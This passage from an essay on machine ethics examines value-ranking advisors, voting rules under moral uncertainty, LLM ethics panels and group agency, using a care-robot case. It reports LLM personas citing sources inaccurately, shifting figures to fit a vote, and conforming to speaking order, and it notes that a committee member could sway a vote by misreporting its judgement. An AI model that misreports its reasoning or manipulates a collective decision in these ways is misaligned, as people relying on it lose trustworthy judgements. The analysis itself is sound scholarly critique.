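The decision also depends on the list of conflicts, which is easier to miss. The example assumes that complying with the law conflicts with protecting privacy, which is odd because one of the laws in question is about protecting personal data. If someone deletes that one conflict but keeps every norm and the whole ranking, the same four steps lead to a different result, in which the speaker complies with the law, protects privacy and *doesn't* report the threat. The law still outranks the user, but its argument no longer attacks the privacy argument, so there is no conflict between them for the ranking to resolve. A decision about whether to alert the authorities to a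 mass killing could therefore depend on one entry in a table of conflicts.

An earlier version of the system depends just as heavily on how it ranks values. *Building Jiminy Cricket* (Liao, Slavkovik and van der Torre, 2019) describes a smart home that detects a teenager smoking marijuana where the drug is illegal. Under the family's norms, the system should tell the parents but not the police. The manufacturer's norms also protect the family's privacy, while the legal norms require the system to call the police. Each argument serves certain values, which the system ranks from highest to lowest as legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, being good to customers, and health.

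The two sides of this dispute each serve several values, so the system needs a rule for comparing sets of values. There are two candidates:

- Under the "democratic" rule, one set is at least as good as another if, for every value in the other set, it has one that ranks at least as high. The case for calling the police includes legality, the top value, so it wins.
- Under the "elitist" rule, one set is at least as good as another if the other set has some value that none of its own values ranks below. Both sets include health, the lowest value of all, so they tie.

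The ranking of values is the same in both cases, but the police come to the door under one rule and may not under the other. Most parents would want a better reason for a police visit than the choice of rule.

In their 2023 paper, Liao and colleagues develop the idea through proofs and worked examples, without testing it in a real device. They class the combination of Jiminy and a system with no ethical reasoning of its own as only an implicit ethical agent in Moor's sense, because Jiminy then does much the same job as Arkin's governor, but using more people's norms.

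### A committee that votes or averages

A committee's members can also be ethical theories, whose conclusions are combined by arithmetic. Philosophers developed this approach for people who are fairly confident in one moral theory, give some credence to another, and still have to act now. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) is a book about this problem.

The simplest proposal handles moral uncertainty like a bet. If theory *i* gives option *a* the score *W*ᵢ(*a*), and one's confidence in that theory is *C*ᵢ, then the overall value of the option is

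V(*a*) = *C*₁*W*₁(*a*) + *C*₂*W*₂(*a*) + ... + *C*ₙ*W*ₙ(*a*)

and the best option is the one with the highest total. Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, warned that this can't be the whole answer, because many moral theories deny that one should always maximize expected value. To average such a theory with the others is already to overrule part of it.

Another problem can arise when Annie refuses her heart tablet and asks her robot to keep this secret. The robot can phone her doctor anyway (A), keep silent (B), or try to persuade her and wait a while before doing anything else (C). Its committee has three members. One scores the options by their effects on well-being, one by duties such as keeping confidences, and one by what a kind and honest carer would do. The weights and scores are invented for illustration.

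| Seat | Weight | A: phone | B: keep silent | C: persuade and wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 0.45 | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Duty | 0.35 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Virtue | 0.20 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

Under weighted plurality, each seat gives its whole weight to the option it ranks first. Phoning gets 0.45, silence gets 0.35 and persuasion gets 0.20, so the robot phones the doctor.

Under a weighted average, persuasion scores 0.45 × 7 + 0.35 × 6 + 0.20 × 10 = 7.25. Phoning scores 4.5 and silence 4.7, so the robot tries to persuade Annie. Plurality missed this option because it ignores everything except first choices, and persuasion is an acceptable second choice for two of the seats. In fact, phoning would lose a straight contest with either of the other options by 0.55 to 0.45. (When a committee votes on several linked questions, its majority judgements can even be inconsistent, which matters for whether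 the committee could be an agent in its own right.)

Suppose the designer of the duty seat used a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10. Its scores become 0, 100 and 60, in the same order and proportions as before. But the totals are now 4.5 for phoning, 36.2 for silence and 26.15 for persuasion, so the robot keeps Annie's secret.

### Comparing scores between theories

The duty seat still has an official weight of 0.35, but after the change it has about 84% of the real influence. A much smaller change, tripling the duty scores, would have been enough for silence to beat persuasion by 11.7 to 11.45. The original average is much less sensitive to the weights. The utilitarian seat would need a weight above roughly 0.71, with the other two keeping their proportions, for the robot to phone the doctor. People would probably argue about this committee's weights, though the scales could matter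 more.

It's hard to say what scale the designer should have used. Two thermometers in different units can be compared because they both measure temperature, but nobody has a similar way to establish how many points of damage to Annie's health equal one point of broken confidence. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, suspect that the judgements of theories as different as utilitarianism and an ethics of duty may be fundamentally incomparable. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, complains that philosophers have drawn practical lessons from moral uncertainty too simplistically.

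Ecoffet and Lehman respond with a principle they call proportional say, which holds that a theory's influence should depend on how much confidence one has in it, not on the size of the numbers it uses. They tested two ways to apply it.

The first is variance voting, which MacAskill and others had already defended for single decisions. It rescales each theory's scores by their typical spread around the average, so using bigger numbers doesn't give a theory more influence. A simple version for Annie's case alone subtracts each seat's average from its scores and divides the results by its standard deviation. The weighted totals are about −0.25 for phoning, −0.18 for silence and 0.43 for persuasion. Persuasion wins again, and multiplying the duty scores by ten would leave these totals unchanged.

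The other method, Nash voting, gives every theory the same budget to spend on votes for or against actions. The program multiplies each theory's votes by the confidence in that theory and takes the action with the highest total. A separate program for each theory learns by trial and error how to spend the budget to best serve that theory.

### What happened when the theories voted

Ecoffet and Lehman tried both methods on versions of the trolley problem in a simulated grid world. All harm to people counted under the utilitarian theory, but only harm that the agent itself caused counted under the duty-based one.

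In the simplest version, the agent could let the trolley hit some number of people or divert it into one bystander. Under Nash voting, the theory with more credence won however many people were on the track, although one would expect the utilitarian view to carry more weight as the number grew. This happened because each theory's voting program used its whole budget on the theory's preferred action, even when the preference was slight. When the agent faced two trolleys in a row on a single budget, without knowing how serious the second case would be, the voting programs learned to save some of the budget for the second case, and the stakes began to affect the result. Variance voting took account of the stakes even with one trolley.

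In a harder version, the agent could push a large man in front of the trolley, divert it into two people, or do nothing and let it hit a larger group. Pushing was best on the utilitarian theory (−1, against −2 for diverting) and worst on the duty-based theory (−4, against −1 for diverting and 0 for doing nothing). Diverting was a compromise, one point below the best option on each theory. Nash voting essentially never chose it, while variance voting did so whenever the two theories had similar credence.

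Tactical voting was part of the problem. When Ecoffet and Lehman trained the voting programs without giving them information about which theory they would face, Nash voting did sometimes reach the compromise. Human committees have the same problem when members exaggerate their preferences to get their way.

So far variance voting looks better, but it has a strange weakness. When Ecoffet and Lehman gave the agent an extra "doomsday" action that would harm a huge number of people, the agent became more likely to do nothing about the trolley, even though neither theory ever favoured the doomsday action.

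For example, suppose five people are on the track, and the agent has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in the duty-based theory. Diverting the trolley kills one person and scores −1 on both theories, while doing nothing scores −5 on the utilitarian theory and 0 on the duty-based one. Without the doomsday option, the two scores lie two standard deviations apart on each theory, so the agent follows the theory with more credence, utilitarianism, and diverts the trolley. Doomsday scores −300 on the utilitarian theory and −10 on the duty-based one. Including it widens the utilitarian spread so much that the gap between diverting and doing nothing shrinks to about 0.03 standard deviations, compared with about 0.22 on the duty-based theory. The agent now does nothing, so five people die, although it would never have chosen doomsday.

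Nash voting was immune to this problem in Ecoffet and Lehman's test. A designer could also delete the doomsday option, but they point out that it isn't clear how to do this in less obvious cases. They connect the difficulty to Arrow's theorem, which shows that no fixed voting rule can always both respect unanimous preferences and ignore irrelevant options, unless it lets one voter dictate the result. A committee's designers therefore have to choose which of these faults to accept.

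Ecoffet and Lehman ran these experiments in tiny simulated worlds and wrote the scores by hand. The results don't show how well either method would handle Annie's situation, where nobody has supplied scores. They are better evidence about the voting rules themselves, since there is no reason to expect a rule that misses an obvious compromise in a toy world to find one in her flat.

### Who chose the committee?

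Designers still have to take sides when they install a committee, although the committee was supposed to let them avoid it. Whoever sets up Annie's robot has to decide which theories get seats, how much weight each seat has, what scales the theories use and how to combine their scores. As the trolley experiment shows, they also have to choose the list of options. These are moral choices, even when they look like settings. In the care robot example, the scores could have justified any of the three actions, depending on the voting rule and the scale.

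Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, make the same point about any attempt to replace moral theory with a procedure for combining opinions. Slavkovik is one of the designers of Jiminy, so she isn't hostile to the whole idea. In their example, a program must decide whether to remove a post containing the famous photograph of a naked girl who has survived a napalm attack. Removing it has one consideration in its favour, the protection of children. Leaving it up has two, since the picture is historically important and in the public domain, but the child's nudity counts against it. The same considerations give different results under different rules. If an action needs at least two points in its favour, the program may only leave the post up. If any objection is a veto, it may neither remove the post nor leave it up, because removing the picture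 also suppresses a historical document.

Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that the weights could come from a survey of the people affected. *Computer Says I Don’t Know* (2021) develops a related idea, using a statistical model to represent moral differences in society as a small number of groups with distinct preferences. But a weight of 0.45 for utilitarianism could mean that it is 45% likely to be correct or that 45% of people lean towards it, and a popular theory can be wrong. A designer who uses a survey still chooses whom to ask and treats popularity as a reason to give a theory more weight.

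A more basic objection in Annie's case is that she has no seat on the committee. Her wish for secrecy affects the result only through how it counts under the three theories. Baum and Slavkovik draw on the economist Amartya Sen's idea that some decisions belong to particular people and that a collective procedure shouldn't overrule them. They think this is especially relevant to personal devices and household robots. If Annie is clear-headed and nobody else is at risk, perhaps she should be the one to decide whether her doctor is told. Giving her a seat with a weight of, say, 0.25 would not be enough, because the other seats could still outvote her. Someone would have to decide which questions the committee may not consider.

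The designers can reasonably reply that every machine that acts in morally difficult situations embodies choices like these, and that a committee at least puts them where people can find them. Baum and Slavkovik conclude that, without agreement on moral principles, the best available procedure makes its assumptions explicit and remains open to scrutiny and revision. In an extended abstract of *The Jiminy Advisor*, Liao and colleagues argue that engineers shouldn't simply settle the conflicts before releasing the machine, because its stakeholders may change during its lifetime. With Jiminy, engineers can add or remove a stakeholder and trace which stakeholders supported each decision. Ecoffet and Lehman likewise show how designers could change the credences without retraining the whole system.

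This is a good answer to the charge that a committee hides its designers' values, but a less convincing answer to Annie. The robot could explain that it phoned her doctor because the utilitarian seat had the most weight, but if she asked why, it could only say that somebody set it that way. Jiminy could likewise explain its decisions only as far as the rule that ranks the law above the user.

People also have to do the revising. Ecoffet and Lehman fix the credences in advance and describe a machine that could revise its own as an ambitious goal for future research. Even if Annie convinced everyone in the room that the robot had given her privacy too little weight, the committee would keep deciding cases the same way until an engineer changed the credences.

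## What happens when language models deliberate as an ethics panel?

A committee of language models seems to avoid this problem. Nobody has to supply scores or list the conflicts between arguments, because the members read about the case in ordinary words and answer one another. If Annie objected to the robot's plan, a member could change its vote in response. Several teams have run such panels since 2025, and some of their experiments help show whether members change their verdicts for good reasons.

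### Thirty-two ventilators for 58 patients

*Simulating Ethics* (Zohny, 2025) introduced ADEPT, a system in which language models are instructed to play roles, called personas, that debate a medical dilemma and then vote. Each persona has a file that sets out its main principle, the questions it typically asks, how it decides, its style of argument and the moves it should avoid. OpenAI's model o3 played every role.

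Zohny tried the system on one case. A health authority in England expects 58 patients to need ventilators within 72 hours, but it has only 32. The panel had to recommend one of four rules:

1. Reassessment: give the ventilators to the patients most likely to survive, check every 48 hours, and move a ventilator to someone else if its user gets too much worse.
2. Tie-break lottery: rank patients by the same survival score and draw lots if there is a tie for the last ventilator, with an extra ticket for health staff and people from the poorest areas.
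3. One-shot allocation: rank patients once, and never take a ventilator from one patient to give it to another.
4. Worker bonus: follow the first rule, but add a point for essential workers.

Six personas made opening statements, wrote rebuttals and voted by secret ballot. Zohny then held a second debate with two of the six replaced.

| Persona | Vote in debate 1 | Vote in debate 2 |
|---|---|---|
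| Disability-rights advocate | Lottery | Lottery |
| Intensive-care nurse | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Consequentialist | Reassessment | Lottery |
| Virtue ethicist | Lottery | One-shot |
| Catholic bioethicist | Lottery | (not on panel) |
| Care ethicist | Lottery | (not on panel) |
| Deontologist | (not on panel) | One-shot |
| Legal adviser | (not on panel) | Lottery |

The lottery won by four votes to two both times. Zohny concludes that a panel's membership can materially change the outcome, but here it changed only who supported the lottery and why. Three of the four personas that sat on both panels voted differently the second time (Zohny gives the number as four in his abstract, but his tables show three).

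Some of the reasons behind these votes look weak. In the first debate, the consequentialist calculated that reassessment would save six to nine more people than a fixed allocation. In the second, it also counted lost public trust, lawsuits and staff trauma, and calculated that the lottery would do better. It never explained where the new figures came from, and Zohny himself calls the reasoning "adaptively convenient". The care ethicist supported its claims with inaccurate citations.

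Several personas on both panels supported the lottery rule on the grounds that it would stop doctors from taking a ventilator away from one patient to give it to another. But the rule, as worded in Zohny's appendix, doesn't mention this. The personas seem to have treated the omission as a ban, so both majorities may have depended on a ban that wasn't in the proposal.

Zohny ran each debate only once, with the model on a setting that makes its answers vary, and he acknowledges that two debates are too few to show how the system typically behaves. The nurse might have voted for the lottery if Zohny had run the first panel again. So the experiment is a good demonstration of how to build a panel, but weak evidence that the new members caused the votes to change.

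### Groups that accept more harm

*Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) used a design that better isolates the effect of discussion. Each of six models (GPT-4.1, Llama 3.3, Gemma 3, QwQ, Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3) rated moral dilemmas alone and in groups of two or three copies of itself, with no ethical theories assigned. The groups talked for six rounds and tried to reach a consensus, and then each member gave a final rating in private. Ratings ran from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), and the team repeated each trial three times.

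Groups of models were more likely than single models to accept harming one person for the sake of others. The difference appeared in "personal" dilemmas, such as pushing someone to his death to save five people, but was not significant in "impersonal" ones, such as flipping a switch with the same result.

For the personal dilemmas, the estimated shift was 0.594 in log-odds, so discussion multiplied the odds of a rating above any given point on the scale by about 1.8. A model that rated an act above 4 in 20% of trials when working alone would do so in about 31% of trials in a group. The estimates for individual models ranged from 0.57 for GPT-4.1, where the effect was significant only in groups of three, to 1.65 for Gemma 3.

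One of the published discussions shows how the ratings can rise. In the case discussed, a parent in wartime must give one of two children to a doctor whose experiments will kill the child, or the doctor will take both. The first copy of the model mentions the coercion and the chance to save one child, and rates choosing a child at 2. The second copy praises this analysis and gives a 3. The next ratings are 4 and 5, and the rest stay at 5. Later messages add the psychological toll on the family and the phrase "moral resilience", but the main reasons for the 5 were already in the first message. A 5 may well be more reasonable than a 2, since many people would forgive the parent, but it's hard to find an argument in the discussion that justified the change.

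Human groups also become more utilitarian when they discuss such dilemmas. Keshmirian and colleagues took their method from a study by Marta Rokosz and colleagues, which separated three possible causes of this shift. Groups might be more sensitive to consequences, less sensitive to moral rules, or less reluctant to act. Only greater sensitivity to consequences explained the shift in humans.

With all six models pooled, the result looked similar. The only significant increase was for actions that had the best consequences and broke no moral rule. But individual models differed. Groups of GPT-4.1 became more accepting of actions that broke a rule to get the best consequences, and groups of Llama 3.3 became more favourable even to some decisions with the worst consequences.

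Keshmirian and colleagues also suggest that some groups became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. They report that impartiality increased for the pooled models, but five of their six estimates for individual models are negative when read as labelled. The evidence that a shift happens is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any explanation of it.

### Do the panels keep track of the reasons?

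Groups could shift for a good reason if discussion brought out facts that a single member had missed. *The Deliberative Illusion* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether discussion preserves the important facts. The study used 710 personal disputes from Reddit in which human readers had disagreed about whether the poster was in the wrong. A language model broke each story into short facts and marked as critical those whose omission could change the verdict. Each group member received some of the facts and an initial position, and the group then talked for three rounds.

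By the last round, groups of GPT-4.1 had stopped mentioning between 54% and 65% of the critical facts, depending on which members could talk to each other. Groups of the newer models Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 had dropped about 22%. Some of this may be harmless, because people also stop repeating what everyone in the room knows. Wan and colleagues also tested GPT-4.1 on a separate set of news issues. Copies that worked alone for three rounds lost 19% of the critical facts, compared with 68% in a full discussion, so most of the loss came from the conversation.

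Wan and colleagues then took clearer moral cases that a single model had judged correctly when given all the facts. After a group discussion, the final verdict was wrong in 19.2% of them. This result sounds worse than it is, because a test that includes only cases the single model got right can detect new mistakes but not corrections of old ones.

A more direct test of reasons-responsiveness is to change the facts and see whether the decision changes too. *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems for multi-criteria decision-making* (2026) does this with three agents that assess how a clinic is running. One change in the clinic's conditions moved their average score for overtime by about 2.5 points before they deliberated, but only about 1.3 afterward. The effect of a different change on the waiting score fell from 0.59 to 0.19. If the agents had only moved toward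 their average score, the average effect would have stayed the same, so the discussion seems to have made them less sensitive to the facts. The decisions were about running a clinic rather than about ethics, but the same problem probably arises at least sometimes in ethics panels.

Verdicts can also depend on who speaks first. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debate, for up to four rounds, who was to blame in 1,000 Reddit disputes. When GPT-4.1 and Claude answered at the same time, they agreed immediately in 66% of cases. GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of these debates, compared with 28.2% for Claude.

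The pattern changed when the models took turns. Claude and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time if Claude went first, but only 40% of the time if GPT-4.1 did. So GPT-4.1, the model least likely to change its position in the other format, was the most likely to conform when taking turns. It could read Claude's explanation in both formats, so the quality of Claude's arguments can't explain the difference.

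The models cited more of the same values when they reached agreement. One may have persuaded the other, or it may well have copied the other's justification along with its verdict. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose the disputes that divided Reddit users most, ran each experiment once, and say that newer models have already overtaken the ones they tested, so the exact figures may not hold for current systems.

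More capable models may not fix this. *12 Angry AI Agents* (2026), which uses twelve personas to recreate the jury from a well-known film, reports that a model's flexibility is more closely related to human-like persuasion than its capability is.

### Does a persona hold the view it voices?

Designers usually decide in advance what a persona will stand for. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a system for teaching ethics through group discussion, whose designers specified the values each agent should emphasize and told it to reflect them consistently. If such an agent keeps defending privacy, this shows that it follows instructions well, but not that it thinks privacy matters.

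ADEPT's personas did more than repeat their instructions. The nurse, for example, proposed changing the reassessment rule to give each patient a trial of five to seven days and to adjust the scores for disability. Hills's tests of moral understanding include whether someone can apply a principle to a new problem and explain the result. So a persona may hold a view for as long as the debate lasts.

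But that would be a very thin way of holding a view. Zohny writes that ADEPT's nurse "shifted" its vote between the debates, but these were separate runs, and the second nurse had no information about the first one's vote. It had not changed its mind, and it had no earlier vote to defend. If a human nurse voted differently at next month's meeting, her colleagues could ask why, and she would have to defend her earlier vote or admit that it was a mistake.

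People also argue for positions they have been assigned. A barrister may defend a client she believes is guilty, and a hospital's lawyer may speak at a meeting for a law he dislikes. The difference is that they also have opinions of their own. The barrister can tell her husband what she really thinks, and in an extreme case she can resign.

If anything on these panels has a view of its own, it is more likely to be the model than the personas it plays. Wan and colleagues found that in 66% to 76% of the Reddit cases, a group's majority matched the answer the model gave when asked directly, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. This happened even though the members had started from assigned positions. But a tendency to give a certain answer is less than a settled view, and the models that Keshmirian and colleagues tested changed their ratings after talking to copies of themselves.

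The personas also resemble Walter, the robot whose helpfulness depended on one line of code. Zohny could replace the Catholic bioethicist with a deontologist by loading a different file, and nothing else in the system was relevant to whether the Catholic bioethicist had been right. By the standard that Walter failed, the values in those files aren't the personas' own.

### Six voices from one model

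A committee is more useful when its members make different mistakes. Suppose three doctors are each right 80% of the time about whether a patient understands what she is refusing. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 90% of the time. If they always make the same errors, the majority will be right only 80% of the time, and their agreement will make people too confident.

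Personas that share a model are probably closer to the second case. Zohny suggests that the lottery may have won twice because o3 leans towards solutions that seem fair or uncontroversial, whatever role it is playing. If so, using different personas wouldn't remove the bias, because they would all share it.

Designers can make the members disagree more without making them independent. When Wan and colleagues told the members to be stubborn, the groups remained more divided but preserved hardly any more of the facts. Instructions can also produce agreement. In *Narration-of-Thought*, Cooper and Velásquez (2026) had three agents with different stakes in a dilemma debate it and vote on a compromise. When told to list everyone affected, think through the consequences and state any uncertainty before committing, the agents reached full consensus in 95% of a set of test cases where the debate had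 previously ended in a standoff. These instructions are sensible, and the compromises may have been good. But if a designer can raise or lower agreement by rewording a prompt, agreement alone is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

Using models from different companies should help, because they start from different positions. In Sachdeva and van Nuenen's simultaneous debates, GPT-4.1 initially cleared the author of blame in 79% to 85% of cases, compared with about 55% for Claude and 51% for Gemini.

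Mixing different models may also help a group keep critical facts, but the results don't establish this. On the news issues, a group of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 kept 60% of the critical facts, compared with 36% for a group of three GPT models. But when every member could talk to every other, groups made up entirely of Gemini 3 kept 65%, and groups made up entirely of Qwen 3.5 kept 72%. The mixed group may have done better than the GPT group simply because Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 are better at keeping facts.

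### Human committees have the same faults

A verdict that depends on who sits on the panel or who speaks first may still be the machine's own judgement, since human committees aren't very different. A hospital's ethics committee would sometimes reach another conclusion with a different chaplain or lawyer. Zohny points out that such a committee usually meets in only one configuration, so nobody finds out what a different one would have decided. Professional rank and institutional pressure also influence its members, and human groups drift towards utilitarian answers too. If these influences prevented a verdict from being a real judgement, very few committee verdicts would qualify.

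The reply is convincing about membership, because a new member who knows something the others don't can change a verdict for a good reason. ADEPT's legal adviser argued that no English legal authority supports taking a ventilator from one patient solely to give it to another. If that is correct, the other members should have taken it into account.

It is less convincing about speaking order, which gives nobody a reason to change a verdict. Speaking order also affects human meetings, for instance when a senior doctor speaks first and everyone else defers. But people generally regard that as a failure of judgement, and a good chair tries to prevent it.

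A nurse on a hospital ethics committee is a moral agent before the meeting begins and remains one however badly it goes, but a machine's committee is supposed to be the source of the machine's moral judgement. The fact that human committees are also flawed removes one objection to calling the machine a moral agent. If the personas on its committee hold no views of their own, though, that fact gives no reason to call the machine one.

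Direct comparisons with real ethics committees would help. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) tested single models on dilemmas about rare diseases, and a follow-up with hospital ethics committees is under way to compare the models' choices with those of experts. The choices may not match. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) reports that models reliably simulate human responses at some stages of thinking about healthcare decisions, but deviate systematically on the decisions with serious consequences.

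Designers could also run a simpler check on a panel with fixed membership. They could give it the same case many times with the speaking order shuffled, and then change one morally important fact. In Annie's case, the panel should keep her secret about the tablet that only makes her more comfortable, whether the persona that speaks for duty goes first or last. It should reconsider if the tablet is her heart drug. A panel that did this reliably would be responding to reasons in at least one sense, even if none of its personas held a view. In that case, only the panel as a whole could have made the judgement.

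## Could the committee be an agent in its own right?

Philosophers have developed a theory of how companies, courts and states could make judgements that belong to none of their members. They call such a collective a group agent, meaning an organised body that has beliefs and goals, and acts on them, as a unit distinct from its members. If the theory also holds for software, a robot's committee could have views even though the personas on it have none of their own.

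The philosopher Peter French applied this idea to companies in the 1980s. Courtenage (2023), in *Intelligent machines, collectives, and moral responsibility*, explains that French traced a company's agency to its "Corporate Internal Decision Structure", which consists of a chart of who has which role and who answers to whom, and the policies that people in those roles follow when making decisions. A manager who approves a new factory in line with the structure decides for the company and not just for herself. List and Philip Pettit later developed a more general theory, which covers any suitably organised collective and shows how its views can differ from those of its members.

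### Why a company and not a crowd

Talk of group agents could be just a figure of speech. Anthony Quinton thought that to call the working class determined to resist a law is only to say that most workers are. List (2019), in *Group Responsibility*, replies with an argument that has two premises:

1. Social scientists cannot explain what some collectives do without treating them as agents.
2. If people can't explain a thing's behaviour without ascribing a certain property to it, they have a provisional reason to believe that it really has that property.

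So we have a provisional reason to believe that some collectives really are agents. Economists, for example, explain what a firm does by assuming that it wants profit and has beliefs about its market. Scholars of the Cold War treated the United States and the Soviet Union as two players in a game. Physicists have the same kind of reason to believe in gravity, and in both cases a better theory could remove that reason.

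A crowd of pedestrians fails this test. Each pedestrian is on some errand, and once an observer knows the errands, treating the crowd as an agent explains nothing more. Workers on strike and two friends carrying a sofa downstairs are harder cases, because they coordinate and may share an intention. But their individual beliefs and intentions are still enough to explain what happens. List therefore counts these cases as collective or joint action and doesn't add a further agent.

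Simple machine committees do poorly on this test. Three weighted seats decided whether Annie's robot should phone her doctor. The weights, the scores and the voting rule explain every decision that committee could make, so nobody needs to add that it wants to protect her. We can also explain why the heating came on without attributing beliefs to a thermostat, even though List says that a thermostat can be interpreted as an intentional agent because it registers the temperature, has a target and acts to close the gap. His argument therefore gives no reason to think that a thermostat has beliefs, and the same is true of the three seats.

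A panel of language models has a better chance of being an agent, because nobody can work out its verdict from a short table. An engineer might find that "the panel is trying to protect Annie's privacy" is the only manageable explanation of what it does. Even then, the agent might be the model that plays all the roles rather than the panel. Wan and colleagues found that a group's majority usually matched the answer the model gave on its own. In those cases, the model's own tendencies already explain the verdict. To be an agent itself, the panel would have to show a stable pattern that the model doesn't show alone.

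### Three consistent members, one inconsistent committee

Such patterns can arise from the way a committee combines its members' judgements. Suppose Annie has refused her heart tablet and asked the robot to tell nobody. Its committee must decide whether to override her refusal by phoning her doctor. All three members agree that the robot should phone her doctor if and only if Annie is at serious risk (p) and serious risk justifies overriding a refusal (q).

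Member 1 accepts both claims. Member 2 thinks that Annie is in danger but that a clear-headed adult may refuse treatment anyway. Member 3 thinks that danger would justify a phone call but that one missed tablet isn't dangerous.

| | p: serious risk? | q: does serious risk justify overriding? | r: override? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
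| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each member's views are consistent, but the majority verdicts are not. A robot that followed every majority verdict would hold that Annie is at serious risk, that serious risk justifies phoning, and that it shouldn't phone. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma.

A committee can avoid it with a premise-based rule. The members vote only on p and q, and the program derives r from the results. Since p and q both pass, the robot phones the doctor, although two of the three members think it shouldn't.

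A group's judgment can differ even more from its members' judgments. In List's main example, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. He is liable only if he did the action, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid. Each judge rejects a different one of these conditions and accepts the other two. Each condition therefore has a two-to-one majority, so under the premise-based rule the court finds the defendant liable, although no judge thinks he is.

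With three members, this needs at least three premises. Majorities for two premises require at least four "yes" votes, but three members who all reject the conclusion can cast at most one "yes" vote each. Majorities for three premises require at least six, which the members can reach by casting two each. If the robot's committee also had to judge whether phoning would do any good, the robot could phone against its members' unanimous opinion.

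The problem goes beyond one badly designed rule. List reports the general result that a democratic group that wants consistent judgements on logically connected questions can't always follow the majority on all of them. It could vote only on r, but then it would have no view about p or q. It could also let one member decide everything, which would be consistent but not democratic.

List and Pettit infer that a group's view on a question is not simply its members' views on that question. The members' votes on all the questions, taken together, still determine it. Suppose Member 3 changes its mind about both premises, and now thinks that Annie is at serious risk but that this wouldn't justify overriding her. The votes on r are still one for and two against, but q now fails, so under the premise-based rule the robot stays silent. Someone who knew only the votes on r couldn't tell whether the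 robot would stay silent.

The inference seems right, but it doesn't show that the group is an agent. A spreadsheet could apply the premise-based rule and produce a verdict that none of the voters agrees with, and the spreadsheet wouldn't believe it either. If the group's view differs from its members' views, that shows only that any agent here would be something other than the members.

The rule also gives designers another moral choice, because choosing between a vote on the premises and a vote on the conclusion decides whether the robot phones Annie's doctor. A member that aims only for a particular result can also manipulate the vote by misreporting its judgment. If Member 2 falsely denied that Annie was at risk, the committee would reject p and the robot would not phone the doctor.

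Still, a premise-based rule gives a committee collective reasons for its decisions, which many panels lack. ADEPT's personas argued at length about ventilators but voted only on which proposal to adopt. The panel chose the lottery without adopting any of its members' reasons, so it had no collective reason for its choice. The Jiminy advisor comes closer to having one, because it can build a single argument from several stakeholders' norms.

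### A committee with a past

A committee that is consistent within one meeting may still lack a standing point of view. Suppose the three members decide in March, by two votes to one, that missing a heart tablet puts Annie at serious risk. In April she refuses treatment for an infected cut, and they decide that serious risk justifies overriding a refusal. In May she refuses the tablet, and they vote two to one against phoning her doctor.

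If the committee dissolves after each case, no panel has contradicted itself. Three panels have given three answers, and Annie can't ask the May panel to account for what an earlier one decided. If the committee has a memory and a duty to be consistent, it has to resolve the conflict between the May vote and its earlier decisions. It can phone the doctor against the wishes of most of its members, or withdraw its March or April decision and explain why. Either way, its past decisions affect what it does next.

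The second kind of committee is much more like the bodies that philosophers count as group agents. Courtenage quotes Kendy Hess, who thinks that a company's structure embodies a coherent set of commitments about how the world is and what matters in it. Toni Erskine, who studies international relations, gives a list of requirements. In Erskine (2024), *AI and the future of IR*, an institution is a moral agent if it has:

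- an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities;
- a way of making decisions that can commit it to something some or all of its members oppose, and that lets it reflect on its reasons;
- a way to turn those decisions into action;
- an identity that lasts over time;
- a conception of itself as a unit.

Most states and many companies qualify as agents in their own right. A "coalition of the willing", a group of states formed for a particular war, does not, because it has no formal structure through which to deliberate and act as one. The member states are responsible for what the coalition does. A committee of personas that a program assembles for one case and then deletes is similarly loose, but it has no member states to take responsibility for what it does.

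Memory alone would not fix this, since a filing cabinet also preserves past decisions. A rule that the committee must always repeat itself would not fix it either, and could bind Annie for years to one early mistake. Erskine expects an institution to review what it did, compare the results with its own values, and change its rules if necessary. Suppose that after the robot phones the doctor, Annie stops telling it anything about her health. A committee that treated this as a reason to reconsider its April decision would have something like a developing view of its own. ADEPT's panels did not do this, because each debate started afresh from the persona files.

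### Companies as artificial intelligence

List thinks that group agents such as companies are a special case of artificial intelligence that runs on social "hardware". Human and animal agents run on biological hardware and robots on electronic hardware, while a company's hardware is people following procedures. He draws on functionalism, the view that something is a mind or an agent because of how its states work together, whatever they are made of. If he is right, people who hold companies responsible already accept one kind of responsible AI.

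List's three conditions for responsibility (moral judgement, information and control) are therefore the same for all three kinds of agent. For him, control requires that the agent has more than one option and that its own intentional state makes the difference to what it does. A board that discusses a safer plan and rejects it meets both requirements, but a person whose arm jerks in a spasm fails the second.

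A robot with a committee could meet most of these conditions. It could have Annie's medical record, and it could either phone or stay silent. If it phoned because the committee judged that it should, and would otherwise have stayed silent, the judgement made the difference. The capacity for moral judgement is harder to meet. List thinks that well-organised companies have this capacity, partly because they have compliance departments and ethics committees. Pettit calls such organisations "conversable", meaning that people can challenge their actions with moral reasons and get reasons in return.

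In this picture, though, the moral agent is the company, and the ethics committee is one of the parts that help make it an agent. List compares a group's members to parts of a body. The visual cortex and the muscles contribute to what a person does, but the person does it, and this would remain true even if an artificial agent replaced one of the parts. By the same reasoning, the best candidate for moral agency in Annie's flat is the whole robot, which perceives, remembers, deliberates and acts. A committee that only returned verdicts to a separate planning program would be more like a department than a company.

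### What the human members contribute

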